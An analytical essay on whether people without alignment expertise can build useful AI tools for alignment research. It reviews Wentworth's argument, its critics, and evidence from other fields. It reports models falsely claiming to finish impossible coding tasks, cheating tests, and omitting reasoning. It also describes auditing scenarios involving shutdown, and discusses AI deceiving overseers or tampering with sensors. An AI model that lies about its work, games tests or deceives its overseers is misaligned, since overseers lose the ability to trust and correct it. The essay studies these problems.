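# Building AI tools for alignment research without alignment expertise

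## The tools, their builders and the research they are meant to help

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. AI tools for alignment research are programs, most of which now use a language model, that do part of this work or speed it up. They range from search engines for papers to agents that run whole experiments. Since about 2022, a fair number of people have hoped to speed up the field with such tools, and many of those who set out to build them have never done alignment research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in March 2023 that building a valuable tool requires the expertise these builders lack.

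Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, which is separate from how capable it is and whether its aims are good. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a 2026 Transformer article on automating safety research, gives an example of each distinction. A model that tries to do what its user asks is aligned with that user even if it isn't capable enough to succeed. A model that runs a phishing attack for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

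### Testing for lies, and defining them

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model lies under pressure. One way to apply pressure is to set the model a programming task that nobody could complete and then look at what it reports. The researcher writes a batch of such tasks, runs the model on each of them many times and counts the runs in which it claims success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cite two results of this sort from the developers' own publications. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. (The two figures measure different things, so they don't rank the models.)

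This is empirical alignment research, but deciding what counts as a lie is conceptual work. The model may have misjudged its own output and reported the success it thought it had. Language models tend to overrate their own work, and Seth Herd, an alignment researcher whom Transformer interviewed, doesn't regard that as deception: "That's what it actually thinks for that moment." If a lie requires the speaker to know the statement is false, such a report is only a mistake, and the researcher needs an account of what it means for a language model to know something. Omissions are also hard to classify. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out of its written reasoning some of the information it had used to reach its answers. Running the experiment again won't settle whether that is lying. The researcher has to propose a definition, look for cases it gets wrong and revise it.

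If this goes well, it produces an operationalization, which is a precise definition or measure that stands in for a vague concept. The 29% is only as informative as the operationalization it is based on.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) expects people to have more trouble judging conceptual research than empirical research. He thinks empirical research resembles normal science, which humanity has a decent record of evaluating. People check conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a weaker check.

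### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A second distinction, separate from the one between empirical and conceptual research, is between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues, following Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, treat it as a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, so people can verify a result and experts reliably agree on it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

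Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define what makes a photograph a photograph of a bus, but almost anyone can check whether a machine has found the bus. Supervision becomes difficult when human judgement is systematically flawed, and the paper calls these cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

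In the study of lying, counting false reports is crisp once lying is defined. It is a fuzzy question whether a rate of 29% on contrived tasks is relevant to how the model will behave in an office, even though the study is empirical. A proof about a formal definition of lying is crisp, even though it is part of a conceptual project.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research involves more fuzzy work than capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do harm if it had the chance, but can't safely give it that chance. So researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results.

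### How much of the thinking a tool takes over

A literature search tool leaves nearly all the thinking to its user. It returns earlier papers on deception in language models, perhaps with summaries, and the researcher works out which matter. A coding assistant turns a description of the experiment into a program. This replaces real work, but the researcher has already chosen the experiment, and many of the assistant's mistakes become apparent when the program runs.

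A theorem prover checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, and some provers also search for the proof. A researcher with a formal definition of lying might want to show that a certain training method never rewards it. The prover can confirm each line of the argument, but the proof will pass this check even if the definition misses half of what people mean by lying.

All of these are weak AI tools, meaning that the person still does the decisive thinking. An auditing tool, which searches another model for bad behaviour, takes over some of that thinking. In *Alignment Is Not Solved*, Leike (2026) describes how his team at Anthropic uses one. A researcher gives an auditing agent a scenario, such as the target model working as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing imminent shutdown unless humans come to harm. The agent tries to draw the target into misbehaving, and a separate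 language model then reads the transcript and scores it. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment available so far.

An audit ends in a score, which can make it look more clear-cut than it is. Bowkis and colleagues list the judgement calls involved: which behaviours to look for, how to construct the environment, how to interpret a given transcript and how to present the results. The builder makes these calls in advance or the agent makes them during the audit, and either way the researcher who reads the score may not see them.

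The most autonomous of these tools is the automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments itself. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build one at roughly human level. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the plan, which was to build this researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years. The team collapsed, and Leike now pursues the same goal at Anthropic.

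How much of the work an automated researcher would take over depends on the stage. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which agents optimise against measures that people have chosen, while people set the direction and judge what the results show overall. In a later stage, the agents also devise the measures and the research programmes, and the human researchers are like a funding body that reads reports from its grantees. We are at the early stage. Transformer cites a four-level scheme of automation by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, and places the existing examples, including auditing agents, on the lowest level.

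### Where the hope came from

The idea of using AI to help with alignment research is older than the tools built for it. In 2019, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, asked whether an AI research assistant was as attractive a stepping stone as it seemed. The proposal people usually cite is *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment*, which Leike, then at OpenAI, published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2022. In software, a minimal viable product is the smallest product that does the job. Leike's version was an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors.

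Leike thought that humanity can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may not be among them. He saw building a system that helps with the research as a more modest goal. Such a system needn't be smarter than the best experts, because machines work faster and can try more things in parallel. It needn't be fully aligned either, because it can work without access to the open internet and can withhold some information as long as it is sometimes helpful. Leike also thought the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let organisations make progress by spending money on computing power.

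Much of the proposal rests on the premise that evaluating an idea is often easier than having it. If so, a person could sample a hundred or even a million alignment ideas from a model and keep the best. Leike defended the premise by arguing that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, good proposals by humans won't get adopted either. The main drawback, he conceded, is that empirical alignment research resembles other machine-learning research day to day, so a system that helps with alignment could well speed up other machine-learning research more than it speeds up alignment.

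The post drew a long discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. One researcher said that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as humans doing the research themselves. The same researcher added that if alignment is the most important task to automate, working on alignment a lot is a great way to learn how to automate it. Another commenter disputed the premise about evaluation, arguing that selecting for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. The two sides didn't settle the disagreement, but they agreed that a great deal depends on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment.

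Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* was an early attempt to get evidence on whether AI could help with alignment research. Ought, a research organisation, offered $200 to $2,000 for each contribution to a dataset of alignment research tasks. It wanted to make progress on the disagreement over that question and to steer AI development towards helping.

In December 2022 Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, came to believe that AI tools could transform intellectual work. He had long felt that building tools to help build a friendly AI was possible in principle but pointless, because it would be faster to skip the tools and think about the problem directly. He had been picturing a goal-directed agent with the goal of solving alignment, and he thought that if we could build and trust one of those, we should skip the intermediate step. He now considered better autocomplete, smart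 literature search and code assistants more plausible. His remaining worry resembled Leike's, that everyone else would use these tools too, and that they would probably help engineering more than philosophy.

The phrase has since come to describe a more ambitious goal. Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Talk on Automating Alignment* uses "alignment MVP" to mean the safe automation of alignment research at the level of top human experts. None of the tools on Steiner's list would qualify, and evidence for one goal shouldn't be counted as evidence for the other.

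### Few researchers, many engineers

In his 2023 post, Wentworth put the number of people with more than a couple of years' experience on the hard central problems of alignment in the low dozens at most. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covers a much wider group. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy. If technical research kept growing at the 21% a year the analysis found, it would have a little over 700 full-time equivalents in 2026.

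The estimate is rough and probably too low. The author looked at the team pages, LinkedIn and published work of about seventy organisations and made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each. The small entries for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30) surprised readers, and one inferred from the upward revisions of earlier years that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher.

Even so, the figure of 600 doesn't overturn Wentworth's estimate, since most of those people work on something other than what he had in mind. The active organisations listed under "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what goals and agents are, have eight people between them. The categories are coarse and surely miss conceptual researchers inside the larger groups. Still, someone who wants to watch experts do conceptual work before building a tool for it has very few experts to ask.

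People who can build software around a language model are not so scarce. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, which reports research by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang at Carnegie China, gives 25,677 unique authors for the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, up from 9,617 in 2022. The pool of possible builders is larger still, because building a typical tool of 2023 didn't require the ability to publish at NeurIPS. Such a tool was a chat wrapper, a web page that sends the user's question to somebody else's language model with some fixed instructions and displays the answer. Any competent web developer could make one. Unsurprisingly, most would-be builders come from this large group.

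### From chat wrappers to agents

Chat wrappers returned text that the researcher then had to act on. The agents of 2026 operate computers. Given a description of an experiment and some supervision, they write the code, run it and plot the results.

Leike reported in January 2026 that his colleagues at Anthropic still wrote most of their research code by hand at the beginning of 2025, but that a year later Claude Code, the company's coding agent, wrote almost all of it. By then, he said, Claude could also carry out standard procedures mostly on its own, such as running evaluations or fine-tuning a model on examples, and it read most of the transcripts. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's models had passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview.

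This is a company's report on its own product, and it describes who does the work, not how much faster the research goes. *Alignment Is Not Solved* reports an informal poll, taken around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That is a lot to give up for software, but much less than one would expect if writing code had accounted for most of the team's productivity.

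In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that execution is no longer the main bottleneck. Africa argues that alignment research is now limited by the work of turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Writing in March 2026, Africa says that AI can help brainstorm formalizations but can't yet judge whether one captures the right concern, and that this is unlikely to change within 18 months. Leike is less worried, because decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. Both may be right, since choosing an experiment can take an hour but determine whether the next month's work is useful.

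AI agents probably make it harder for engineers who have never done alignment research to contribute. In 2023 they could at least offer their engineering skills. By 2026 an alignment researcher can get much of the engineering from an agent, so an outside builder has to contribute something else, such as knowledge of which behaviours to look for in an audit.

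## The argument that the tools need the expertise they are meant to supply

Wentworth thinks most outside builders don't know what to look for. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he discusses a more ambitious plan than building tools, which is to hand the research itself to an AI system. He asks whether a better user interface would help people who don't know the field. He thinks it would, but its designer has to be an expert or work closely with one to know which mistakes the interface has to prevent. He adds that tools for alignment research in general have the same main problem.

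Wentworth doesn't present this as a formal argument. With its assumptions made explicit, it has four premises:

1. A tool for the hard problems of alignment is valuable only if it guards against the failures that matter for those problems.
2. Designers guard only against failures that they know about or would recognise if they saw them.
3. Knowing or recognising those failures is a large part of alignment expertise.
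4. People want the tool because alignment expertise is scarce, and most would-be builders don't have it.

It follows that most would-be builders can't make a valuable tool for the hard problems, because making one takes the expertise the tool was supposed to supply.

Wentworth uses "the hard problems" to mean the problems of aligning systems significantly smarter than people. He excludes tricks that most people expect to stop working once AI systems get reasonably intelligent, so someone could be very good at making today's chatbots behave and still lack the expertise he has in mind. The argument also does not apply to ordinary search tools and coding assistants, which Wentworth considers useful. Their users catch many of the failures themselves.

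The premise most open to doubt is that designers guard only against failures they know or would recognise, since some safeguards also work against mistakes nobody anticipated. A theorem prover rejects an invalid step whatever confusion led to it, and a tool that keeps full transcripts lets a later reader find problems its designer never thought of. But the prover catches only errors of inference, and the transcripts help only if someone who would recognise the problem reads them. Such general safeguards mostly move the need for expertise from the designer to the user.

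Wentworth illustrates what good design can do with the example of an aeroplane whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the gear by accident, until a little rubber wheel was added to the landing-gear lever. The example is encouraging, but a landing without wheels is hard to overlook, whereas a wrong conclusion about whether an AI system is aligned can look just like a right one.

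### What goes wrong without the knowledge

A builder who lacks alignment expertise may solve the wrong problem. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a collection of operationalizations so that it will propose new ones. An expert might quickly see that the definitions in the collection are ad hoc and would fail under pressure. The builder can't see this, and so builds a tool that produces more ad hoc definitions. This wastes the builder's time and the funder's money, but does little other harm as long as experts can see that the tool is bad and don't use it.

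A tool that hides a failure is worse than having no tool. For example, an honesty test that counts only outright false statements will give a good score to a model that misleads people by leaving things out. A researcher who read the model's answers might have felt uneasy about them, but the score now gives them a reason to think the model is honest.

Engineers often make up for their ignorance by releasing something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth argues that this method fails if nobody can tell that anything has gone wrong, and that people who don't know enough to delegate a task successfully also tend not to know enough to notice that they've failed. User studies won't fix this if the users have the same blind spot as the builder. A satisfied user of the honesty test would correctly report that it's quick and gives clear results.

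### Asking GPT-3 whether we will be happy

Wentworth's main example involves GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to continue text that a user typed in. The model has produced a plan, and the user asks whether people will be happy with the outcomes of carrying it out. GPT-3 responds with the kind of text that would follow such a question on the internet, which may well be a reassuring yes.

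In the example, somebody then examines the model with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network is computing from its internal activity, and finds that it is just predicting what text typically follows the question. Their boss is relieved, reasoning that the model isn't trying to deceive them, so they can trust the answer.

The interpretability finding is correct, but the boss has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Ruling out a lie doesn't show that the answer was an honest judgement, because GPT-3's answer was neither. It had no particular connection to what would happen if people carried out the plan. Wentworth compares the mistake to one that people could make with older, hand-built AI programs, where a programmer might label a variable "will_kill_humans". If the program sets that variable to 99% false, the value is no evidence about whether the program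 will kill anyone.

To prevent the mistake, an interface designer would have had to know that people tend to read text in a chat window as somebody's opinion about the world, and that GPT-3's text wasn't one. Wentworth suggests making the interface less like a chat, or introducing each response with a line such as "The mysterious pile of tensors says:" (tensors are arrays of numbers). He doesn't think these are very good ideas, but they show that the difficulty is in knowing what users need, since any web developer could add that line in a minute once someone had explained the reason for it. A designer who worried only about deception would probably have added a lie detector instead, which would have made the boss even more confident.

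The example is hypothetical, and the mistake in it is easy to spot. Wentworth guesses that it would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want AI to solve alignment for them. He adds that in a large organisation, even people who understand the problem may not notice that nobody else is checking for it. He expects real failures to be subtler. His argument relies heavily on this expectation, but he doesn't give an example of such a failure.

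In the discussion under the post, a commenter called DirectedEvolution gave ChatGPT about eight paragraphs describing an open problem in alignment, known as eliciting latent knowledge, and asked for solutions. In the problem, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras and other sensors. They want the system to tell them what it knows about the diamond, even if someone has tampered with the sensors. ChatGPT's first proposal, which sounds sensible, was to train the system to explain its actions and then compare the explanations with the sensor data. But the check would fail when someone has tampered with the sensors, which is exactly when people need it, because an explanation that repeats the false picture will match the data.

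DirectedEvolution then asked how a misaligned system might defeat the proposals, and ChatGPT's list included tampering with the sensors and manipulating the explanations. So the same model could supply the relevant objection to a user who knew to ask. DirectedEvolution didn't claim any of this was new, and wanted only to show that people could delegate some brainstorming and criticism. Another commenter, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, thought the exchange illustrated Wentworth's point exactly.

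### Hiring an expert without being one

Wentworth compares delegating work to an AI system with hiring a person. He opens with "The Expert", a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. On a flat sheet, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other, and a commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that seven would need seven dimensions.

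An expert who took the job anyway might ignore the incoherent parts of the request and do what the client really needed. The expert might instead deliver something that looks right and hide its problems, which Wentworth presumes is a lucrative strategy. Or each side might wrongly think it had understood the other. The commenter Kaj Sotala proposed drawing a line in red ink and then going over it in transparent ink. Wentworth replied that this was how an unfriendly genie grants a wish, satisfying the wording without giving people what they want.

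Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic because the client already has a real expert in the room, whereas in practice she would have had to find one. He quotes *Great Hackers* (Graham, 2004) on what Graham, a programmer and investor, calls the design paradox. A company can't make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste can't recognise one. They can't judge a designer's portfolio, and awards and previous jobs mostly reflect fashion and connections.

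Choosing which behaviour to prompt or train in an AI system presents the same difficulty as choosing whom to hire. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people judge a model's outputs, and the training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. If the judges can't tell expert writing on alignment from a good imitation, they will reinforce both.

Graham's essay supports its opinions with anecdotes, and his claim that American cars are ugly because their makers have bad taste isn't strong evidence. But he also says, in a passage Wentworth doesn't quote, that even as a programmer he can't pick out good programmers when he meets them. He at first took Trevor Blackwell, whom he now considers a great one, for a complete idiot. Programmers find out who is good by working together on difficult problems. If alignment research is similar, an expert who takes a quick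 look at a finished tool may misjudge it, and a builder won't learn much about an expert's judgement from a short conversation. They would both learn more by working on a research problem together.

### Partial, borrowed and missing expertise

On a strict reading, the argument describes a vicious circle in which nobody can build the tool without the expertise or do without the tool. Wentworth doesn't go that far. He thinks partial understanding still helps, and that someone who knows a bit more will usually delegate a bit better. In the GPT-3 example, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would have been more likely to notice the error, though Wentworth wouldn't find the odds comforting. He grants that some people know just enough to get into trouble, but he mostly blames overconfidence.

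If partial understanding gives people partly useful tools, they can start with the research they understand best. Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. He suggests doing a huge amount of it and using the results to help automate conceptual research safely. This would avoid the circularity, provided that progress on research people can check makes them better at judging research they can't. Wentworth puts more weight on that condition. He advises people to work on the difficult parts of alignment rather than the easy ones, so that they know what to ask an AI system when it is ready to work on the difficult parts.

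As another way around this, DirectedEvolution suggested that people who can't verify that a system is aligned may still be able to verify a proposed method for doing so. Wentworth answered by imagining the client from the sketch trying this. Instead of learning about lines and colours, she would hire somebody to work out how to check a drawing and then check that person's plan. He said this obviously wouldn't work for her and that she should go and draw some lines. DirectedEvolution replied that the client does have a good method, looking at drawings and asking for changes, but agreed that alignment has no equivalent because bad solutions can seem convincing.

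Wentworth required the interface designer to be an expert or work closely with one, so the designer doesn't have to be the expert. A designer who has never heard of the GPT-3 mistake can learn about it from someone who has, and the interface can then warn every user. For failures that somebody already understands, the scarcity of experts is a good reason to build the tool, since it lets a few people's knowledge reach many users. The builder then has to find those people and learn what they know.

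But nobody can borrow expertise that doesn't exist. DirectedEvolution gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. He had plenty of money and status to offer for a vaccine but couldn't get one, because there was no standard way to evaluate whether a medicine worked. Consulting more doctors wouldn't have solved this. Wentworth thinks much the same is true of aligning systems far smarter than people. In 2023 he thought it unlikely that anyone would become a proper expert in it very soon. There were no such systems to test ideas on, and he expected that by the time there were, it would probably be too late.

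A builder can partly test which situation applies by showing the tool's output to several experts. If they see a flaw that the builder missed, the builder lacked knowledge that other people have. If they see nothing wrong, the output may be fine, or it may contain a flaw that none of them would recognise, so their approval is much weaker evidence than their criticism. A commenter called aysja gives a hypothetical example of such a flaw, in which a theory of interpretability leaves out a key piece people would need to detect deception.

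Another commenter, Dalcy, proposed using problems that people once couldn't solve and now can. One could train a model only on texts from before a scientific breakthrough, such as Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, and see whether it arrives at something equivalent. The evaluator would already know the answer, which would make trial and error possible. Dalcy doubted this would work in practice. There may not be enough good historical data, preparing and judging it would still take a lot of expertise, and a model that rediscovers old ideas may not do well on new problems.

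### Whether the argument proves too much

Wentworth says the sketch shows what happens by default when people outsource thinking they couldn't have done themselves. In the post's highest-rated comment, Jonathan Paulson objects that this "proves way too much". People outsource such work successfully all the time, and Paulson thinks this is because it's often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it.

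Wentworth replied that in the large majority of common cases, the person could have done the work themselves, like a software manager who used to be a programmer, or the real aim is to keep up appearances in front of people who don't know better, or the product is standardised, like a simple will or mortgage, so it takes little new thinking. At least one of these is true in each case. He also said that experts can tell to some extent when other experts are getting it wrong. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. This is another case of borrowed expertise, because the patient relies on the profession to check the treatment.

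Paulson objected that Tim Cook couldn't have designed an iPhone, the head of Boeing couldn't fully design a modern aeroplane, and Elon Musk couldn't make a Tesla from scratch. Wentworth answered that leaders don't need to be able to do all the work, as long as they could have done any single piece of it, down to the level of standardised products. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could have, and that this is a major reason Apple hasn't had another comparable product since Cook took over. He didn't think anyone at Boeing could, so he expected its planes to be "wildly suboptimal".

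This part of the reply is weak. Wentworth is guessing about the abilities of people he hasn't worked with, and his theory can fit almost any outcome, because he can conclude from a good product that the leader understood the pieces, or from a leader who didn't understand them that the product is worse than it looks. Most people would also call outsourcing successful if it produced an aeroplane that flies, even one that is far from optimal. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had sided with him about ChatGPT, thought Wentworth was overstating things here.

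Simon Fischer raised a simpler case, in which a client who orders software can click around in it and see whether it works. Wentworth said that his uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and that the app is a mess. Fischer pointed out that people don't need to write code to notice that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, and said that his uncle had noticed, but couldn't tell which developers were competent and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found a good one.

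I think Fischer has the stronger argument, at least about apps. A richer uncle could have kept trying. His problem was the cost of trial and error, whereas the argument about alignment is that trial and error can't start.

Fischer also joked that Wentworth's claim would prove that P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that aren't in P. If people could never rely on a solution they couldn't have found themselves, that difference would be of no use to anyone. Wentworth replied, more convincingly this time, that complexity theory starts with a formally specified problem, but when outsourced work goes wrong, it's usually because the specification doesn't match what people want or the other side has misunderstood it. Fischer mostly agreed, but he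 thought Wentworth had framed the problem slightly wrong and that the real difficulty was that people can't specify or verify a solution to alignment.

Outsourcing also fails for more ordinary reasons. The essayist Gwern notes that a highly capable tool can still be useless to office workers because of overhead, friction or missing context, or because they don't know what to use it for. People find it hard to delegate to graduate students and secretaries for the same reasons. Gwern suggests asking whether you could outsource the task to a person who worked for free. If an alignment researcher couldn't, the obstacle may have little to do with the AI's capability. But missing context is easier to fix than missing expertise, since the researcher has the context and could write it down.

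Wentworth had already qualified his claim in his first reply to Paulson, where he said that problems are the default but not guaranteed, and that he expected mild failures to be more common than total ones. With that qualification, the argument no longer applies to delegation in general. It applies best to work that isn't standardised and whose failures the client can't see, and there are good reasons to think conceptual alignment research is often like this.

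### Whether doing the research by hand is any better

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made a different objection. He compared two plans, one in which humans solve alignment and one in which they get AI systems to solve it. If humans are too incompetent to recognise a good idea when they see one, then both plans are doomed, and their incompetence isn't a reason to prefer doing the work by hand. (Byrnes preferred that plan anyway, for other reasons.)

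Wentworth answered that people who want to outsource the work are usually trying to avoid the hard problems, and so haven't tried to understand them very deeply. James Payor, another commenter, added that people with no good approach of their own were using the plan to outsource alignment as a justification for speeding up dangerous technology. These claims about motives may be true of many people, but they don't show that delegation would fail for someone who had worked hard on the problems first.

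Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that the description didn't fit him. He thought people should do object-level alignment research now, partly or even mostly to be in a better position to automate it later. He reasoned that if today's alignment researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they are also reasonably likely to succeed given many AI systems of roughly human level. He acknowledged that future research might need skills so different that today's best researchers couldn't assess it, and that many AI systems working at once may not be a good substitute for time. Still, he thought Wentworth's argument was far from conclusive. He also noted that non-experts work productively with experts all the time and that the sketch is a parody. Wentworth called him a good role model on the question of doing the research now.

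By this point they disagreed less than it had seemed. Both wanted people to learn alignment by doing it, and they differed mainly about how likely those people were to delegate successfully afterwards.

DirectedEvolution put Byrnes's objection in terms of verification, arguing that people can't trust a solution from an AI system or a human without a reliable way to verify it. Wentworth agreed that this is true at any given moment, but said that as people come to understand alignment better, they can verify more and so delegate more.

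I find this the best reply to Byrnes. Someone who works on a problem by hand for a year may fail to solve it but still learn to recognise several bad solutions, and may learn much less by spending that year collecting answers from an AI system. That is a reason to worry more about automated researchers than about weak AI tools, whose users still do the decisive thinking and can learn from it.

aysja gives another reason why the two plans might not be equally hopeless. Anything about a proposed solution that people can't measure or don't understand is something that a capable system could exploit, if it were working against them. Delegation then depends on a range of ability in which a system is smart enough to solve new scientific problems but not smart enough to deceive its users successfully. aysja isn't sure that such a range exists. Human researchers make mistakes and sometimes deceive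 each other too, but their colleagues have had a lot more practice at catching them.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

People still refer to Wentworth's argument, and a July 2026 retrospective on the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar links to *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*. But the GPT-3 example is outdated. Developers now train language models to answer questions and carry out tasks, so a model's answer depends more on what it has learned about the subject than GPT-3's did. Someone who asks a current model about the likely consequences of a plan may get a useful assessment.

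A manager could still make the same mistake as the boss in Wentworth's example. A model that wrongly reports having finished a task may only have misjudged its own work. A test for deception could then find none, and the manager could wrongly conclude that the task was finished.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023, thought Wentworth had not been charitable enough, mainly because he didn't engage with the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. She considered training a model to explain its answers in whatever way is most useful to the audience, but noted that people without alignment expertise would have no reliable way to test whether this training carried over to alignment research. She also worried that a reckless developer might ask its own AI system for advice and get a reckless plan. Kosoy thought outsourcing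 might be of some use to developers who moved one step at a time, spent a long time reflecting on the AI's proposals and had strong guardrails against superhuman deception, but she added that nobody yet knows how to build those guardrails.

Better models also make it easier for a builder to learn about failures. In 2023, ChatGPT could already name sensor tampering when someone asked it to attack its own proposal. A builder in 2026 can ask a far more capable model to list the failures that alignment researchers have written about and check a tool's design for them. This lets the builder draw on alignment expertise with little effort, so ignorance of well-known failures is harder to excuse.

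It's less help with failures that nobody has described. Even with known failures, a builder who gets a list of forty possible ones still has to decide which of them matter for this tool.

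## How much domain experience matters to tool builders in other fields

Wentworth estimates how much a lack of expertise hurts a builder by imagining a start-up that makes tools for biologists to use in a wet lab, where people work with chemicals and living samples. If none of the founders has much experience of wet-lab research, he guesses that they are about ten times less likely to build a very useful product. This assumes they do plenty of user studies, including the techniques designers use to separate what users say matters from what actually matters to them. If the founders skip even those, he guesses that their chance falls by a factor of a hundred to a thousand.

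Such a start-up could still make money by switching to another product, selling something slightly useful at a very low price, or pitching to managers who buy software they never use. Wentworth doesn't count any of this as building a valuable tool, so sales figures alone couldn't prove him right or wrong.

A commenter thought a factor of ten was too large and guessed that inexperience makes founders 30 to 80% less likely to succeed. Neither of them had data. To see how much the disagreement matters, suppose for illustration that experienced founders succeed 10% of the time.

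| Founders | Chance of success | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 10% | 10 |
| Inexperienced, on the commenter's guess | 2 to 7% | 14 to 50 |
| Inexperienced but with user studies, on Wentworth's guess | 1% | 100 |
| Inexperienced and without user studies, on Wentworth's guess | 0.01 to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |

If a funder backs twenty inexperienced teams that do user studies, and each succeeds or fails independently, Wentworth's guess implies about an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. The commenter's guess implies a chance between 33% and 77%.

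The estimates can lead a builder to opposite decisions about whether to learn the field first. Suppose a year of research makes someone experienced, which is a generous assumption, and building a tool takes another year. In two years, the builder can either learn the field and make one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, or make two attempts without learning it. If each of those two attempts has a 1% chance, the total is about 2%, so learning first is much better. At 7% each, the total is 13.5%, so it's better to start building immediately. The break-even point is a little over 5% per attempt, where inexperience roughly halves the chance of success, and the commenter's range includes values on both sides of it.

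Wentworth's figures also imply that user studies improve an inexperienced team's chances by a factor of 10 to 100, at least as much as the team would then gain from also having experience.

### Tools that work in every field

The commenter tried to think of products that had sped up research and came up with coding assistants, word processors, literature search tools such as Google Scholar and Elicit, and mathematical software from calculators to Excel. Most of these are general-purpose, and their makers can't have known much about each of the fields that now use them.

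The commenter called this evidence terrible, because people outside a field rarely hear of the tools that only that field uses. Another problem is that the makers of these products had experience of the task, if not of every field in which people do it. Programmers who build a coding assistant write code themselves, and anyone who builds a word processor has written documents. The list therefore supports building tools for tasks that alignment researchers share with the builder, such as programming and finding papers, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that only alignment researchers do.

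The commenter also doubted that many products make research even three times faster, and suggested checking by asking whether you would get more done in nine hours without the tool or in three hours with it. The commenter roughly guessed that Google Scholar speeds up research by a factor of 1.3 to 2. If threefold speedups are that rare, there are hardly any examples, by insiders or outsiders, of the success that alignment tool builders hope for, and so there is little evidence for estimating how much experience contributes to it.

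The same commenter wondered whether Wentworth's argument would also rule out useful work by philosophers of science who have never worked in the sciences they study. The commenter suspected that some such work exists but gave no examples.

### Who improves scientific instruments

There is better evidence about laboratory equipment. In *The dominant role of users in the scientific instrument innovation process*, the economist Eric von Hippel (1976) asked whether innovations in scientific instruments come from the companies that sell them or the people who use them. BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by Users*, a survey of research on this question, cites his 1988 work for the finding that users developed about 80% of the most important ones.

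Other industries show a similar pattern. According to BBVA OpenMind, firms that refine oil developed nearly all the most important refining innovations, and users also developed most of the major ones in semiconductor processing. In chemicals, the most widely licensed production processes came from firms that used them. Makers of textiles, guns and sewing machines were important early developers of machine tools.

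These findings favour Wentworth, but we can't calculate from them how much less likely an outsider is to succeed, because the 80% is a share of the successes and we don't know who made the attempts. If users made half of the attempts, theirs succeeded four times as often as manufacturers' did, and if they made 80%, there was no difference. Wentworth's tenfold advantage would require users to have made only about 29% of the attempts, while the commenter's guess would require between 44% and 74%. Far more people use scientific instruments than manufacture them, so users may well have made most of the attempts. In that case, the commenter's guess, or an even smaller gap, is closer to the truth than Wentworth's figure.

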